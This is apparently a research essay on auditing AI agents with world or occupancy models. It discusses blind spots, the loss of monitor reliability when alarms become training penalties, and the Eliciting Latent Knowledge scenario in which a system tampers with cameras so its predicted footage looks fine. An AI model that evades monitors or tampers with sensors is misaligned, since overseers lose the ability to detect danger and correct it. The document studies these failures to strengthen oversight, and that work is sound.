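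One study looked for an agent's blind spots with the help of an outside adviser who could see features the agent could not. In one test, the agent caught falling fruit but couldn't tell good fruit from bad. The researchers measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged states that are real blind spots with the share of blind spots the method finds (1 is perfect). F1 was about 0.99 when a strict adviser labelled randomly chosen states, but between 0.45 and 0.49 when the labels came from the adviser's demonstrations or from correcting the agent during play. A skilled demonstrator moves away from bad fruit and so provides few examples of what happens near it. An auditor's independent logs could have the same gap if they come only from careful operators.

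Recent world models for robots have a similar weakness when most of their training examples are successes. In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), a model generated a convincing video of a robot lifting a milk carton when the robot should have failed. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared seven world models' evaluations of robot policies with results from ordinary simulators and a real robot. They looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving a basket, that sharply reduced a policy's success rate. In one group of simulated tasks, 95.2% of the models' responses understated the effect of the change. Even the model that best tracked overall success rates was poor at predicting the stage at which each policy failed.

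Developers can add failures to the training data. *WorldGuide* (2026) collects them by disturbing a simulator and by running half-trained versions of the policy. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports that fresh failures reduced a model's optimism by 12.4 percentage points but also lowered the values it gave to successful actions. An auditor should therefore check whether the added failures made the model better at separating failures from successes or just lowered the values it gives to both.

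*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) finds that errors are concentrated where training data is sparse, and that signals available while the model runs can predict them. This should help with missing data, but not with the ambulance, because the car's record contains plenty of streets that look the same to the car. An occupancy model has the further problem of training on its own guesses about unrecorded actions.

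### When alarms become part of training

If developers penalise the agent whenever the audit model raises an alarm, the agent can improve its reward either by avoiding danger or by moving to dangerous states that the model scores as normal, and training doesn't distinguish between the two.

The monitor can become less reliable even if the agent never learns to evade it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are dangerous and the monitor catches 90 of them. If training eliminates nine-tenths of the dangerous runs that the monitor catches and none of those it misses, 9 of the first kind and 10 of the second remain. The agent is safer, but alarms have fallen by 90% while dangerous runs have fallen by only 81%, and the monitor now catches 47% of dangerous runs instead of 90%.

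*Rollback* (2026) describes a related problem for agents that learn inside a world model. If the model wrongly predicts that a block will stay upright, the search for good actions can exploit the error and count a failure as a success.

Gao and colleagues' frozen model may show a similar effect, although it gave advice about actions instead of alarms. The agent improved where the model was accurate but not where it was weak, though this is only one run. The model accurately predicted which commands the game would reject, and the share of the agent's commands that were rejected fell from 50% to 18% on tasks with several steps. The model was poor at predicting which moves would end an episode, and the share of episodes that the agent ended by committing to a wrong object stayed at about 63%. In agents trained without a world model, that share fell from 62% to 36%.

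Developers can reduce the problem by keeping at least one audit model out of training and out of decisions about which version of the agent to release. If they use alarms to fix the agent, they need a different test to check whether the fix worked.

### A good prediction without a readable answer

A model may contain information an auditor needs that doesn't appear in its output. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical system that predicts what cameras will show and chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. To predict the footage correctly, the system may have to represent the tampering internally, but the predicted footage would still look fine.

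The same could happen with an occupancy model. Suppose a bump can freeze the delivery robot's camera on an image of an empty corridor. A model of future camera images would correctly predict more empty corridor after the bump. If the overseer had defined the hazard set by what the camera shows, the model would assign that set zero mass even as the robot rolled onto the stairs.

The auditor could train another network to read the model's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the robot on the stairs?". But people can only label cases they can check, and in those cases the true answer is the same as what a person would believe. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that training therefore rewards the network equally for reporting the truth and for reporting what a person would believe. The two differ only in cases like the frozen camera, where a person looking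 at the images would be wrong. Labels from an independent sensor, such as a pressure pad on the stairs, would solve the problem for that one hazard.

Current tools for reading a language model's internal activity have a related limitation. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor three such tools, and none improved its predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But in the cases where that part of the prompt caused the behaviour, the researchers found an explicit statement of the causal link in only 0.6% of one tool's descriptions.

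### Three ways to build the audit model

An auditor can use the agent's own model or train a separate one, either on the same record or on independently collected logs, such as runs by other robots or recordings from cameras in the building.

| | Agent's own model | Separate model, same record | Separate model, independent logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctions lost in the agent's encoder | Also lost | Recoverable if the raw observations show them | Recoverable, including with other sensors |
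| After a policy update | May update along with the agent | Needs retraining | Needs retraining, and the logs may lack the new behaviour |
| Gaps in the agent's data | Shared | Shared | Shared only where the logs have the same gaps |
| Pressure from training | High if the agent learns from its output | Low if developers keep it out of training | Low if developers keep it out of training |
| Extra cost | Low if the model already exists | A second model | A second model and new data |

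The maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues supports using a separate encoder, even one trained on the same logs. The fruit-catching experiment suggests that independent data adds more if someone chooses the situations to cover the agent's likely mistakes. No study seems to compare all three arrangements for an occupancy model.

An auditor who has all three models could learn from their disagreements. If the first two differ, the likely cause is the encoder or the training method, since both learned from the same record. If the two separate models differ, the likely cause is the data. Agreement is weaker evidence, especially between the two models that share a record.

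### Testing the audit on known cases

Whichever model the auditor chooses, they can test it on cases where they already know the answer:

1. **Withhold known regions.** Remove every visit to certain places from the record and retrain the model, including its encoder. If the encoder has already learned from those places, the test will be too easy.
2. **Place known visits in the record.** Send the agent to other places once, ten times or a hundred times, and don't tell the people who run the audit where. Include pairs of scenes that differ only in one dangerous detail.
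3. **Measure what the audit finds.** Count how many withheld regions it reports as unvisited, how many placed visits it finds and how many false alarms it raises. Compare its forecasts with how often the agent actually enters each hazard.
4. **Repeat after each policy update,** using new places and more than one training run.

The number of test cases limits what the auditor can conclude. Like the robot's ten lucky trips, ten detections in ten test cases are weak evidence, because at 95% confidence the audit could still miss up to 26% of such visits. To show a detection rate of at least 99% with the same confidence, the audit would have to detect about 300 test cases without a miss. These figures assume that the test cases are independent and as hard to find as real ones.

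Visits that an auditor arranges may well be easier to detect than visits the agent makes by itself. The three tools that didn't help Karvonen and colleagues with natural behaviour had worked in earlier tests, where some researchers trained a hidden behaviour into a model and others tried to find it. Such training often leaves unusual traces that natural behaviour doesn't. An auditor should therefore also test on visits the agent made by itself, and confirm those visits with an independent source, such as door sensors.

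Researchers have tried most of these steps separately. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* withheld 10 of 210 tasks from a world model's training, and *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* trained models on data with a deliberate gap. In the second paper, a penalty for disagreement between models helped in one experiment and hurt in the repeat, which shows why one training run isn't enough. The hidden-behaviour tests are the closest equivalent to placed visits, and Gao and colleagues repeatedly measured their models' accuracy as the policy changed. The whole sequence remains untested on an agent's occupancy model with auditors who don't know the answers.
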